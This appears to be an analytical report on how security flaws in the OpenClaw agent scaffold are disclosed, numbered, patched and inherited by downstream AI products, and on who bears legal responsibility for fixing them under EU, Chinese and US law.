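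Several kinds of mistake recurred in OpenClaw. Permissions did not always carry over correctly from one step of a task to the next. The software sometimes used several internal names for the same thing, or checked one resource and then acted on another. The auditors recommended that long-running tasks check permissions repeatedly, so that they stop when an owner withdraws access. These findings fit the Texas A&M diagnosis and suggest the problem outlasted the early advisories.

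The audit found no critical flaws, which is good evidence that OpenClaw had improved, since human experts checked the severity ratings. It is weaker evidence that none remained, because auditors can find only what they have time to look for. OpenAI also has an interest in the result, as it runs the programme, donates to OpenClaw's foundation and employs Steinberger.

OpenClaw put the fixes in version 2026.8.1 and in 2026.7.33, a long-term support release for users who want security fixes without moving to version 2.0. ClawBeat published its summary on 21 September, about three weeks after version 2.0 came out. Vendors that updated promptly were therefore protected before the results became widely known.

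### CVE-2026-25253 from private report to public record

In the best-known early flaw in OpenClaw, the browser control page accepted a Gateway address from a web link and sent the user's access token to that address without asking. An attacker with the token could take control of the installation, even one that accepted only local connections.

| Step | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|
| DepthFirst, a security company, finds the flaw and reports it | January |
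| OpenClaw releases the fix in version 2026.1.29 | Late January |
| OpenClaw publishes advisory GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq | Probably between 31 January and 3 February |
| CVE record appears, with a score of 8.8 (high) | 1 February |
| Public disclosure | 3 February |

The disclosure date comes from the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, which warned staff and students about the flaw. That date is two days after the CVE record, perhaps because the university counted from the publication of a fuller technical account. The advisory probably did not appear before 31 January, the earliest date in Zhang and colleagues' collection.

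OpenClaw had the fix ready before the details became public, which is how the process is meant to work. But in March the CVE record's package identifier still pointed to "clawdbot", OpenClaw's original name, so a scanner that searched only for "openclaw" might have missed the record.

A related flaw in a tool the agent uses to contact the Gateway received a separate identifier, CVE-2026-26322, on 19 February. A vendor that copied only the January fix for the control page would still have been vulnerable to it.

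### Private reports and embargoes

Researchers normally report a flaw to the developers privately and agree to an embargo, a period in which both keep the flaw secret while the developers prepare a fix. The embargo usually ends when the developers publish the advisory. flyingpenguin examined 39 OpenClaw advisories and found that they appeared 0 to 13 days after the fixed version was released.

This delay gives users some time to update before attackers can read a description of the flaw. But OpenClaw's code is public, so an attacker can compare the new version with the old one and may work out what the developers fixed. A vendor can do the same, but only if someone there watches the code as well as the advisories.

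OpenClaw, unlike LangChain, does not pay a bounty to people who report flaws. A bounty can attract skilled researchers, but also people who submit anything an AI model produces. According to OpenClaw, the widely used file-transfer project curl ended its bounty in January 2026 after receiving too many worthless reports. OpenClaw received about 12 reports a day without a bounty, so offering one might have made its backlog worse.

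### Who assigns the CVE number

A GitHub advisory doesn't automatically receive a CVE number. Only organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities can assign one. Socket, a software security company, points out that maintainers can publish a GitHub advisory without outside help, but getting a CVE number involves extra paperwork and a wait. Many projects therefore request numbers later or not at all.

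Advisories without CVE numbers became a problem in February 2026, when OpenClaw published more than 200 advisories in three weeks. VulnCheck, a company authorised to assign CVE numbers, tried to claim 170 unnumbered advisories in a single request. MITRE, which runs the CVE programme, refused and called the request a misuse of the coordination process, according to daily.dev (2026).

By 6 May, VulnCheck had nevertheless assigned 376 of the 413 OpenClaw CVE records that flyingpenguin counted, while GitHub had assigned 34 and MITRE 3. The breakdown is slightly incomplete because the Zero Day Initiative, which buys and coordinates researchers' reports, also assigned a number in the spring, as GCVE's *OpenClaw Canvas Path Traversal Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) shows.

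A flaw can be public well before it gets a CVE number. GCVE's *CVE-2026-53806* (2026) describes a flaw that let some commands bypass OpenClaw's checks. The flaw became public on 28 May, but VulnCheck did not reserve the number until 10 June and published the record the next day. A company whose security tools recognise only CVE numbers would have learned of the flaw two weeks late.

GitHub's Dependabot service warns developers when their software depends on a flawed package, but it skips advisories that GitHub's staff have not reviewed, according to VPNCentral's *OpenClaw advisory wave exposes a growing split between GitHub and CVE tracking*. About 8% of advisories across GitHub have been reviewed, according to daily.dev. OpenClaw had published 535 advisories by the end of April, but GitHub's central database held 113 of them in early May. A vendor that relied on automatic alerts would have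 missed most of OpenClaw's advisories, so it should follow the project's own advisory page.

### National databases

Some governments publish their own notices. Germany's federal cybersecurity agency issued one about several OpenClaw flaws on 30 March, before all of them had CVE numbers, and added numbers the next day and again in April.

China has separate national databases, including CNNVD and CNVD, which give flaws their own identifiers. The 360 institute submitted its findings there. Chinese law requires vendors to report flaws in their own products to the government. A flaw in QClaw or AutoClaw could therefore have a Chinese record but no CVE number, so a customer abroad who searched only the CVE catalogue would not find it.

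### What downstream vendors and their customers learn

Tencent probably learns about some OpenClaw flaws before the public does. OpenClaw says a "direct vulnerability-sync line" connects the project to Tencent's internal security team, but does not specify when or in which direction information passes along it. However, Tencent also supplies full-time maintainers who work on security, and people who fix a flaw normally know about it before the advisory appears.

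NVIDIA, which develops NemoClaw, has also contributed engineers and security advice to OpenClaw, but this does not prove that it receives early warnings of flaws. Smaller vendors probably have to wait until advisories are published. They do not have to tell OpenClaw that they use its code, so the project may not know whom to warn.

A private list of vendors could solve part of this problem. Linux distributors have long had such a list, which lets them prepare updates during an embargo. OpenClaw would have to choose the list's members carefully, because each additional company makes a leak more likely. But the present arrangement favours companies that can lend staff to the project.

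Advisories for OpenClaw generally do not name the products built on it. The record for CVE-2026-53806, for example, lists only OpenClaw's own package as affected. This is reasonable, since OpenClaw's developers cannot know whether a flaw is reachable in a product whose code they have never seen. But a customer who searches for "QClaw" or "Scout" would not find the flaw unless the vendor, or someone who had tested the product, had published a separate record.

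NixOS, a version of Linux that packages OpenClaw, shows how a downstream distributor can close this gap. Its security tracker matches each OpenClaw record to the NixOS package and lists the package's maintainers. Matching is easy because the package, unlike QClaw, keeps OpenClaw's name and version numbers.

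## The delay between an upstream fix and a fixed product

The patch gap is the time between an upstream fix and the release of a product that contains it. During that time, attackers can read the advisory or compare the old and new upstream code, while the product's customers have no update to install.

The LangChain bulletins give a rough estimate of this delay. The public record of CVE-2025-68664 dates from 23 December 2025. Red Hat published its bulletin for OpenShift Lightspeed 38 days later, and IBM published its bulletins after 64 days for Cloud Pak for Integration and 106 days for watsonx.data. A company may publish a bulletin after it releases the corrected product, so the actual delays could have been shorter.

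### From the upstream release to the user

A fix goes through six steps before it protects a user:

1. The upstream project releases it.
2. The vendor notices it and decides whether the product needs it.
3. The vendor's developers merge it with their own changes.
4. They test the result.
5. The vendor releases a new version of the product.
6. The user installs that version.

The danger continues after the patch gap ends at the fifth step and lasts until the sixth. New fixes can also arrive before a vendor has dealt with the old ones. Suwansathit and colleagues report that researchers filed 150 advisories against OpenClaw in the last 12 days of February 2026, while its developers were still merging patches for the first 73. A vendor that spent two weeks testing an update that month would probably have released it already out of date.

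Developers may take longer to notice a fix than to apply it. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) examined 52 open-source language models and the software they depend on. Only 17.3% of the projects had pull requests about vulnerabilities, although updating a dependency was enough for 79% of the fixes. Companies with paying customers may do better than these projects.

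How long each step takes also depends on the product's form. One form in the table is a private fork, a copy of upstream code that a company changes and maintains itself.

| Form of product | Example | Likely cause of delay | Who completes the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted assistant | MaxClaw | Testing, because an update can affect every customer at once | The vendor |
| Desktop installer | QClaw | Building a new installer and getting it onto every computer | The user or an automatic updater |
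| Private fork | Cursor, a fork of VS Code | Merging upstream changes with the vendor's own | Depends on where the fork runs |

A hosted assistant can have the shortest delay, but its customers usually can't see which version of the scaffold is running, so they may not notice when a fix is late. A hosted assistant can also run on the company's private fork of the scaffold.

### A fixed OpenClaw flaw in a product's latest version

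In a clear case of the patch gap, the 360 Vulnerability Research Institute found that the latest version of an enterprise product still contained an authentication flaw already fixed in OpenClaw. The flaw, ZDI-CAN-29311, affected Canvas, OpenClaw's visual workspace. Once a program had logged in from an address on a private network, OpenClaw let other requests from that address use Canvas without checking who had sent them.

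The institute wrote that an attacker could gain control of the entire system. OSV's catalogue entry, *CVE-2026-3690* (2026), gives the flaw a CVSS score of 7.4, which is high but not critical, partly because it rates the attack as complex.

The vulnerability was reported privately to OpenClaw on 20 February, according to Zero Day Initiative's *OpenClaw Canvas Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2026), and the organization published its own notice on 30 March. OpenClaw had published its advisory on 4 March, according to GitLab's *OpenClaw Canvas Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2026). The CVE record followed on 11 April, 38 days after OpenClaw's advisory.

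The length of this product's patch gap is unknown because 360 does not name the product or say when it was tested. The advisory had been public for 76 days when the institute published its findings, but the test may have taken place weeks earlier.

360 gives two main causes for such delays. The first is that vendors often get no advance warning, so they can't start work until the upstream fix is public. This explains a delay of days or weeks, but not one of months.

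The second cause is customisation. If a vendor has changed OpenClaw heavily, a new version may not work with those changes. According to its release notes, *OpenClaw 2026.3.31-beta.1* removed one of the ways to run commands on connected machines, and a future major release will drop several older plugin interfaces. A vendor whose plugin used those interfaces would have to rewrite part of the plugin to keep receiving updates.

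Version 2.0's switch to SQLite was a larger change, and Pogorelec tells users to back up before upgrading. A vendor whose own code reads the old session files would also need to update that code and test that customers' conversations were preserved.

A vendor can avoid some of this work by backporting, which means copying only the fix into its older version. But it first has to find the fix, which Zhang and colleagues often could not do.

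Some fixes also require a newer version of the software a product is built on. In a Cursor forum thread, *Outdated VSCode Extensions May Contain Known CVEs*, a user explained that the corrected version of Microsoft's Python extension did not work with the older version of VS Code in Cursor. Cursor's developers could either update VS Code or maintain their own corrected copy of the extension.

Developers sometimes cause the delay when they repair an incompatibility. *SelfHeal* (2026), a study of repairs to agent software, found that developers often deal with incompatible library updates by pinning the library to a specific version. The program works again, but it won't receive the library's later security fixes until someone changes the pinned version.

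### Old browser code in Cursor and Windsurf

The best measurements of this delay in commercial AI products are for two coding assistants, Cursor and Windsurf. Both are forks of VS Code, which is built on Electron, a framework that contains the browser engine Chromium, so a Chromium fix must pass through Electron before it reaches either product.

OX Security's *The curse of the fork when patching is not trivial* reports that both products used VS Code 1.99.3 when the current version was 1.103.2. Their copies of Chromium were six major releases behind, while VS Code's own copy was up to date. That old version of Chromium had at least 80 known vulnerabilities, including four in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited. OX Security acknowledged that a browser vulnerability might not directly affect a desktop application, so the number of inherited flaws that attackers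 could reach may be much lower than 80.

In October 2025, OX Security counted at least 94 vulnerabilities published since the products' last Chromium update on 21 March. It had used one of them, CVE-2025-7656, to crash Cursor in a demonstration attack.

Cursor's security team initially rejected the report because crashes were outside the scope of its reporting programme. Later, in a forum thread titled *Fix your know 94 vulnerabilities you selfish devs*, the team accepted that "we inherit publicly known Chromium n-day CVEs" and said it expected to ship fixes by the end of October. It also said that any realistic attack would require the user to do something, such as follow a link. That lowers the risk, but people who use coding assistants often follow links.

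Cursor probably missed its target. A build from 20 October, seven months after the last Chromium update, still contained Chromium 132. Cursor 2.0 followed on 29 October, but its release notes did not mention a new Chromium version, and users' screenshots of early 2.0 builds still showed the old one, according to KomodoSec (2025). Windsurf's release notes from 17 to 22 October did mention newer dependencies.

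A Cursor user later reported that the product had moved to Chromium 138, which other users in the thread understood to fix CVE-2025-7656. That update would still lack fixes made only in later Chromium versions. In another thread, *Define clear policy on VS Code base updates*, a user complained that Cursor's VS Code base was "half a year or more behind". This is one customer's impression, and nobody appears to have repeated OX's measurements since 2025.

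### Scans of servers on the internet

Several companies have looked for outdated copies of OpenClaw on publicly reachable servers. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 9 February that SecurityScorecard had found control panels at 28,663 addresses in 76 countries and judged 12,812 installations vulnerable to remote takeover. That is about 45% of the number of addresses, but the same article reports that 63% of deployments were exploitable. The two percentages may count different things, since one address can host several installations. Techzine reports a total of more than 40,000 installations from the same research.

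According to HEAL Security, 78% of the exposed installations still used versions with OpenClaw's earlier names, Clawdbot or Moltbot. OpenClaw had released fixes for three serious flaws on 29 January, 11 days before SiliconANGLE's article. Most of these owners therefore did not update in the first days, but the figure does not show how long they took.

The scans are also weak evidence about commercial desktop assistants. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* found 17,470 exposed installations, 98.6% of them with cloud and hosting companies. Most were probably servers that people had set up deliberately, whereas a product such as QClaw runs on a customer's own computer.

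*Ollama in the Wild* (2026) tracked public servers running another AI program, Ollama, over a longer period. Ollama lets people run language models on their own machines. For each of five known flaws, the researchers identified addresses with an outdated version at the start of the study and checked them again at the end.

Only 0.43% to 2.90% of these addresses had been upgraded, depending on the flaw, while 30% to 65% had disappeared. Between 882 and 1,796 new addresses had appeared with versions that lacked the fix. Most of the change therefore came from servers appearing and disappearing. The upgrade rate may be somewhat too low, because an owner could have updated a server and moved it to a new address, but it is still strong evidence that releasing a fix does not get people who run their own servers to install it.

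No published study appears to measure the patch gap across commercial AI assistants. *ASTELD* classifies more than 50 OpenClaw derivatives by their design, but measuring delays would also require knowing which version of OpenClaw each release of each product contains. For desktop products, researchers could collect old installers and identify the version inside. For hosted assistants, they would generally have to rely on the vendor for this information.

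### The risk of updating at once

A vendor has good reason not to install every update immediately, because an attacker may have tampered with it. In early 2026, an attacker stole a maintainer's publishing credentials for Axios, a widely used JavaScript library, and released a version that installed remote-control malware on Windows, macOS and Linux computers.

Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026) report in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* that the compromise affected OpenClaw installations, and that the security firm OneSEC found evidence of the malicious code having run on affected computers. They do not say how many installations were affected or whether any belonged to commercial products.

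Attackers also compromised LiteLLM in 2026. OX lists it among products with MCP flaws, so that year its users had reason both to install an update quickly and to be suspicious of new releases.

Developers can protect themselves from a malicious release by pinning a dependency to one exact version, but they then don't receive security fixes until they change that version. A floating requirement accepts any version within a range. For example, a project that asks for version 1.2.0 or a compatible update can receive the security fix in 1.2.1 automatically, but it can receive malware the same way.

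He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025), in *Pinning Is Futile*, tested how well pinning dependencies works for JavaScript software. They simulated how dependencies would have changed over 12 months in a large sample of projects that use npm. As expected, pinning left projects with more outdated and vulnerable packages. In projects with at least 498 direct and indirect dependencies, pinning the direct ones also did not reduce exposure to malicious updates and could increase it. About 26% of the GitHub repositories in the study were that large.

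A project can pin only the packages it chooses itself, and those packages may have floating dependencies. Pinning also makes it more likely that two parts of a program need different versions of the same package. When that happens, npm installs both, which may explain why pinning can increase the number of packages an attacker could use.

A vendor can avoid much of this problem with a lock file, which records the exact version of every package, including indirect dependencies. This suits a desktop installer that contains all its packages. But a component's lock file has no effect on projects that use it, as He and colleagues explain. A product that downloads OpenClaw through npm during installation could therefore receive package versions that the vendor has never tested.

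Upstream projects may be able to do more than individual vendors. In a second simulation, pinning the dependencies of 100 carefully chosen packages reduced the average spread of malicious updates through npm by nearly 30%. The reduction could reach 75% if npm let packages pass their complete set of pinned versions to the projects that use them.

OpenClaw has also tried to reduce the danger by moving features out of the core and into plugins, so the core depends on fewer outside packages. OpenClaw says two people now handle releases, and each release has to pass a scripted process and receive approval. These release controls make it harder for one person's mistake or stolen password to cause a malicious release, but they don't protect users from a compromised package that OpenClaw still depends on.

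A vendor's best policy is probably to treat security fixes differently from other updates. A routine update can wait a few days in case someone discovers a problem with it, because malicious code in an update can do harm as soon as it runs, while many ordinary vulnerabilities are hard to exploit. That delay would be hard to justify for a flaw such as CVE-2026-25253, which let an attacker take over an installation after the user clicked a link. The vendor could instead copy the fix alone, check it and leave every other package unchanged.

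### Ways to shorten the gap

OpenClaw now offers monthly "extended-stable" releases for users who want fixes without constant new features. The first, 2026.6.33, combined the code of 2026.6.11 with security and reliability fixes from later versions, according to OpenClaw's *On the Road to LTS*. A vendor that uses this series has fewer changes to merge and test with each update.

However, OpenClaw supports each extended-stable release only until the next one appears, with a minimum of one month, whereas long-term support for business software often lasts for years. ClawBeat calls 2026.7.33 a long-term-support release, but OpenClaw presents the extended-stable series as a step towards such releases. A vendor could use 2026.7.33 to postpone the move to version 2.0, but perhaps only by a month or so. OpenClaw's *Release policy* mentions only the core package, so a vendor should check whether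 the plugins it uses receive the same fixes.

Backported fixes also depend on someone recognising which changes matter for security. *Claude Didn't Hack OpenAI. OpenAI's OpSec Did* (Trent, 2026) describes such a failure in other software. In July 2026, researchers broke into OpenAI's community forum through a flaw in an image-processing library. The library's developers had already fixed the flaw, but nobody had treated the fix as a security patch or added it to the older version on the forum's server.

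A component inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists the packages in a product and their versions. It can shorten the second step, because the vendor can automatically compare the list with each new advisory. It does not help with merging or testing, and it works only if it is complete. IBM warns that its own inventories are not always complete. Publishing these lists would also help customers, since a QClaw user could see which version of OpenClaw the product contains.

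Backslash Security suggests that companies also track a "version floor", the oldest release that contains every published security fix. Its example is two sandbox escapes that a vendor fixed publicly without CVE numbers. A vendor could publish the floor for its own product so that customers don't have to interpret OpenClaw's advisories.

Contributing changes upstream shortens the merging step. If OpenClaw accepts a vendor's change, OpenClaw's developers maintain it, and the vendor no longer has to reapply it after every update. But acceptance can take time. In Patch the Planet, which covers 70 open-source codebases, Trail of Bits lists 466 merged fixes and 213 still waiting. A vendor's new feature might wait longer than a security fix, and the vendor may not want to share the feature with competitors.

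Vendors could also share the features that businesses need instead of each building its own. In *OpenClaw Enterprise*, Lin (2026) announced an open-source platform for managing agents in sensitive environments, which could replace some of vendors' private changes to OpenClaw. The platform had not reached version 1.0 by late September, so a vendor that adopted it then would have had to follow another unfinished upstream project.

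## Who is responsible for fixing an inherited flaw

A vendor that fixes a flaw in its copy of OpenClaw can keep the fix private, because the MIT licence doesn't require it to share changes. A vendor can also wait for OpenClaw's developers to fix the flaw, and they can reply that they owe the vendor nothing. Both sides can be partly right, because "responsible" has several senses.

### Four senses of responsibility

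Someone may be responsible for fixing a flaw because they caused it, can fix it for the most people, promised to fix it, or are legally required to fix it. The table applies these four reasons to a flaw in OpenClaw's own code. The last column covers EU law, which has the most detailed rules.

| Party | Caused it? | Whom can they protect? | What have they promised? | Must they fix it under EU law? |
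|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer maintainer | Perhaps, by writing or approving the code | Everyone who installs the update | Very little | No |
| OpenClaw Foundation and its sponsors | Indirectly, through decisions about design and staff | Everyone who installs the update, if they pay for the work | To keep OpenClaw under the MIT licence | No, but the foundation probably has lighter duties |
| Owners of MCP | Only if the flaw comes from the protocol or its official kits | Every product that installs a corrected kit | Depends on the kit | Probably not |
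| Product vendor | Partly, by choosing and shipping the code | Its own customers | Whatever its contracts and policies state | Yes, from December 2027 |
| User | No, unless they changed a setting | Themselves | Nothing | No |

Responsibility for fixing an inherited flaw can change over time. Before OpenClaw releases a fix, its developers are mainly responsible. Once a fix exists, a vendor that keeps shipping the old code shares the responsibility. For example, 360 found an authentication flaw in an enterprise product that OpenClaw had already fixed in its own code. If the vendor has released an update and the user has ignored it for months, the user is also partly responsible.

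The dispute over MCP is largely about which sense of "responsible" matters most. OX Security stressed how many products Anthropic could protect, while Anthropic left the checking to each product's developers.

### What the parties have promised

OpenClaw's developers supply the software under the MIT licence "as is", without a warranty, and accept no liability for damage it causes. A vendor accepts these terms when it copies the code. Its customers usually have a contract only with the vendor, so the vendor's terms and consumer law determine what they can expect.

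OpenClaw's security policy adds little to the licence. In it, the developers describe the project as "a labor of love" and set no deadline for fixing a flaw. They also expect anyone who reports a flaw to suggest a remedy, and they give lower priority to reports without one. That is reasonable for a free project, but a company that pays for software would expect the supplier to find the remedy.

The policy also assumes that everyone who logs in to a Gateway is a trusted operator, so OpenClaw does not offer separation between them. A vendor that offers this separation to customers sharing a Gateway therefore has no grounds to ask OpenClaw to fix a leak between them.

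OpenClaw Wrapper, a separate project that adds a web application and automated workflows to OpenClaw, has a more specific policy. Its developers aim to acknowledge a report within 48 hours and assess it within five working days. However, they don't accept reports about the OpenClaw Gateway, and tell people to send those to OpenClaw instead. This is sensible for the repair, because OpenClaw's developers can fix the Gateway for everyone. But OpenClaw's developers don't know who uses the wrapper, so only the wrapper's developers can warn those people or make sure they have a safe version.

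Both projects could reject a report of prompt injection. The wrapper's developers exclude such reports because their software doesn't run a model directly, and OpenClaw excludes them unless the attack crosses a boundary. The wrapper also has a weak default of its own, since its policy lists shell commands in workflows as enabled but recommends leaving them disabled.

When Microsoft announced Scout, it said it was contributing a feature to OpenClaw that lets organisations check whether their installation meets their security rules. This should help other users find unsafe settings, but it doesn't repair flaws in the code.

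Microsoft's other protections are in its own product, Scout. Microsoft says Scout treats the agent's container as untrusted and keeps access tokens and policies outside it. An attacker who exploited a flaw in OpenClaw's code should therefore gain less in Scout than in an ordinary installation. Neither announcement commits Microsoft to sending its security fixes to OpenClaw, so Scout's customers may be better protected than OpenClaw's other users.

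### The cheapest fix and the unpaid maintainer

One option is to make whoever can fix the flaw at the lowest cost responsible for fixing it. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi similarly argued in 1970 that the law should generally place the costs of an accident on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost.

For a flaw in shared code, this usually points upstream. Suppose that 50 vendors use OpenClaw and that writing a fix takes 10 hours. If each vendor writes its own, the total is 500 hours. If an OpenClaw maintainer writes one fix and each vendor spends 2 hours merging and testing it, the total is 110 hours:

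10 + (50 × 2) = 110

The numbers are invented, but the saving is large whenever merging a fix is much easier than writing one. A single upstream fix also reaches people who run OpenClaw themselves and vendors its maintainers don't know about, and it avoids 50 slightly different repairs, some of which would probably be wrong.

The usual reply is that unpaid maintainers owe nothing to companies that profit from their work. They gave the code away with a clear disclaimer, and those companies chose to use it. If being able to help created a duty to help, a maintainer's unpaid workload would grow with the project's popularity, and some people would stop publishing useful code.

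This is a good argument against making maintainers work for free, but it doesn't show that each vendor should write its own fix, because vendors could pay the maintainer to write a shared one. In the example, each vendor could pay for 12 minutes of the maintainer's time and still save nearly 8 hours. However, each vendor would save slightly more if the other 49 paid, so voluntary funding tends to fall short.

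The reply also suits a lone volunteer better than it suits OpenClaw. OpenClaw's foundation has paid staff and large donors, so it is fair to expect more from the project. But even an unpaid maintainer who invites private reports of flaws should either deal with them or tell people that nobody will.

A weak default is often easiest to fix in the product, because a vendor can restrict its own assistant without affecting OpenClaw's other users.

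### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) places the main duty on the vendor. It covers hardware and software that companies supply on the EU market and that connect to a device or network. A "manufacturer" is anyone who develops such a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name, even for free. A company that sells OpenClaw under its own brand is therefore the manufacturer of the whole assistant, including the parts it copied.

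The Act treats a desktop assistant and the vendor servers it needs as one product. If Tencent sold QClaw in the EU, the duties would cover both the program on the user's computer and the Tencent gateway that passes messages to it. An assistant that runs entirely in the cloud, such as MaxClaw, probably falls outside the Act and under separate EU rules for cloud providers. The European Commission published guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy complains in *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* that some cloud services may still have to follow both sets of rules.

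Most of the vendor's duties begin on 11 December 2027. Several of them bear directly on the problems of inherited code.

| What the vendor must do | What this means for an assistant built on OpenClaw |
|---|---|
| Take care when using other people's components, including free ones | Check OpenClaw's record of updates and known flaws, or test the code |
| Release the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities | Install or copy OpenClaw's fixes before each release |
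| Supply a secure default configuration | Reconsider settings such as running commands without approval |
| Fix vulnerabilities without delay during the support period | Keep merging fixes, normally for at least five years |
| List the product's components and publish details of the flaws it has fixed | Tell customers which versions of the assistant had each flaw |

The Act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an attacker could use effectively under practical conditions. A vendor that ships flawed code nobody can reach has therefore not necessarily broken the law.

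The five-year minimum will be hard to meet with OpenClaw, which may support an extended-stable release for only a month. The period can be shorter if people will use the product for less than five years. A vendor can also stop fixing an old version if customers can move to the latest one free of charge and without other costs. Neither exception would apply to a company that sells a heavily modified copy of OpenClaw and then loses interest in it.

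The list of components must cover at least the packages the product uses directly. The vendor doesn't have to publish it, so a customer may still be unable to look up which version of OpenClaw an assistant contains. The duty to publish details of fixed flaws should help customers more, because those details must let them identify the affected product.

Under the Act, a vendor that finds a flaw in a component must also report it to the component's maintainers and repair it in its own product. If the vendor has written a fix, it must share the code with them. The vendor pays for the repair, but other users of the component can benefit from it. The maintainers don't have to accept the fix, and reviewing it takes time, so the rule may also give them more work.

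### Reporting attacks

The Act's reporting duty already applies. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability in their products that they know attackers are exploiting (European Commission, *Safer and more secure digital products*, 2026). The duty covers products that were on the market before that date. It also covers flaws in components, so a vendor can't leave the report to OpenClaw.

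The vendor sends its report through an online platform to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The platform was running by 14 September (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* guide, the vendor must send a warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours of learning of the attack, then a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The vendor must also inform the affected users.

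A vendor that ignores these duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Small companies don't face a fine for missing the 24-hour deadline. Sending a report doesn't in itself increase a company's liability.

The duty to report to the authorities applies only if there is reliable evidence of an attack. A vendor whose product contained all 24 of the flaws that Trail of Bits confirmed in OpenClaw would not have to report any of them unless someone had exploited one.

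### Lighter duties for open-source stewards

The Act has a separate category, the open-source software steward, for organisations that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use and keep it viable. The OpenClaw Foundation appears to fit this description, since it supports a single project that many companies build products on.

A steward must have a written cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of flaws. It must cooperate with the authorities, and it must report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that it is involved in development. The Act doesn't require it to fix a flaw by a certain date, and the authorities can't fine a steward.

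It is less clear when stewards must start reporting. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) names them alongside manufacturers and gives no separate date. But under the Act, only the article on manufacturers' reports takes effect early. The article on stewards takes effect with most of the other rules in December 2027. The later date seems the better reading, although a cautious foundation could start reporting now.

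Volunteers who contribute code to a project they aren't responsible for have no duties under the Act. Companies don't make a project commercial by donating money or engineers' time. The position of a very influential sponsor is harder to judge. OpenAI funds the foundation and employs Steinberger, and an authority might ask whether it also helps to keep OpenClaw viable. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that the Commission's guidance doesn't clearly exempt organisations that give only incidental support.

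### The Product Liability Directive

The Cyber Resilience Act lets authorities punish a vendor, but compensating injured users is mainly the role of the European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). Under this directive, a person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless.

The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, which would have left a one-day gap after the old directive ended. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May. Each member state must pass its own law to put the directive into effect, so some details will vary.

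The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes clear that software counts as a product, including software that people use over the internet. An assistant such as MaxClaw could therefore come under the liability rules even if the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover it.

The directive exempts free and open-source software, such as OpenClaw, that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. According to the recitals, if a vendor puts such software into a commercial product, a person injured by a defect in the software can claim from the vendor but not from its developers.

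Under the directive, the vendor can't make OpenClaw reimburse it either, because it can recover money only from others who are also liable. The vendor also can't copy the MIT licence's disclaimer into its own terms and rely on it against an injured customer, because the directive doesn't allow contracts to exclude this liability.

However, the directive covers only some of the harm an assistant can do. A user can claim for injury, damage to property that isn't purely for professional use, and loss or corruption of data they don't use for work. It doesn't cover leaked data, purely financial losses or claims by companies. Those are large gaps, because stolen passwords were the main danger in the LangChain flaw and products such as Scout mostly handle work. Data protection law or the customer's contract may help in those cases.

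### China and the United States

China's rules on network product vulnerabilities, in force since September 2021, require faster and broader reports than the EU's. A vendor must report a flaw in its product to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it, whether or not anyone has exploited it. The vendor must also fix the flaw promptly, tell users how to protect themselves and, if the flaw is in an upstream component, immediately notify the supplier. So if Tencent finds a flaw in the OpenClaw code in QClaw, it must notify both the ministry and OpenClaw.

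The Chinese rules also forbid giving details of unpublished flaws to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's supplier. Tencent can still report a flaw to OpenClaw, but a Chinese researcher might hesitate to discuss it with an independent expert abroad. The government may also learn of a flaw before a fix exists, which worries some foreign security experts because its intelligence agencies could use the information.

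The United States has no general federal law like the Cyber Resilience Act, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against companies whose security practices are unfair or deceptive. The credit agency Equifax agreed in 2019 to pay at least $575 million after it failed to install a fix for Apache Struts, an open-source framework, and attackers stole data about 147 million people. In 2022 the FTC warned that it might also act against companies that failed to deal with the Log4j flaw. Equifax ran the flawed software on its own systems and didn't sell it in a product, but the case shows that using free code doesn't excuse a company for ignoring a known fix.

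An injured American user would mostly depend on contract law and state product liability law, though courts disagree about whether software counts as a product. The federal government can also set conditions when it buys software. From 2022 it moved towards requiring suppliers to confirm that they followed secure development practices, but in January 2026 it dropped the government-wide requirement and let each agency decide.

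### A worked case in the EU

Suppose Marta, who lives in Spain, buys a desktop assistant from a German company in January 2028. The assistant contains OpenClaw. A criminal sends her an email with a malicious attachment, and a path traversal flaw in OpenClaw lets the attachment overwrite her family photos. She has no backup and pays a specialist €600 to recover them.

The German company must fix its product without delay. If OpenClaw has already released a fix, the company has to merge it and release an update. Otherwise, it has to find a remedy itself and share any code it writes with OpenClaw. A fix from OpenClaw's developers could protect far more people, but EU law doesn't require them to release one.

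The company must also warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning about the attack, and inform its users. If the company found the flaw itself, it must report the flaw to OpenClaw. The foundation may have to send its own report if it is a steward, takes part in development, and knows about the attack.

Marta can claim the €600 from the company. She has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. She probably can't tell which version of OpenClaw was in the assistant, but if her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose the evidence. If she can show that the company broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, the court will presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

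The company can't reduce its liability to Marta by blaming the criminal. It might pay less if she was also at fault, for instance by refusing a security update for months. If Spanish law allows the defence, the company can also try to prove that nobody could have discovered the flaw with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defence would fail if OpenClaw had already published an advisory about the flaw.

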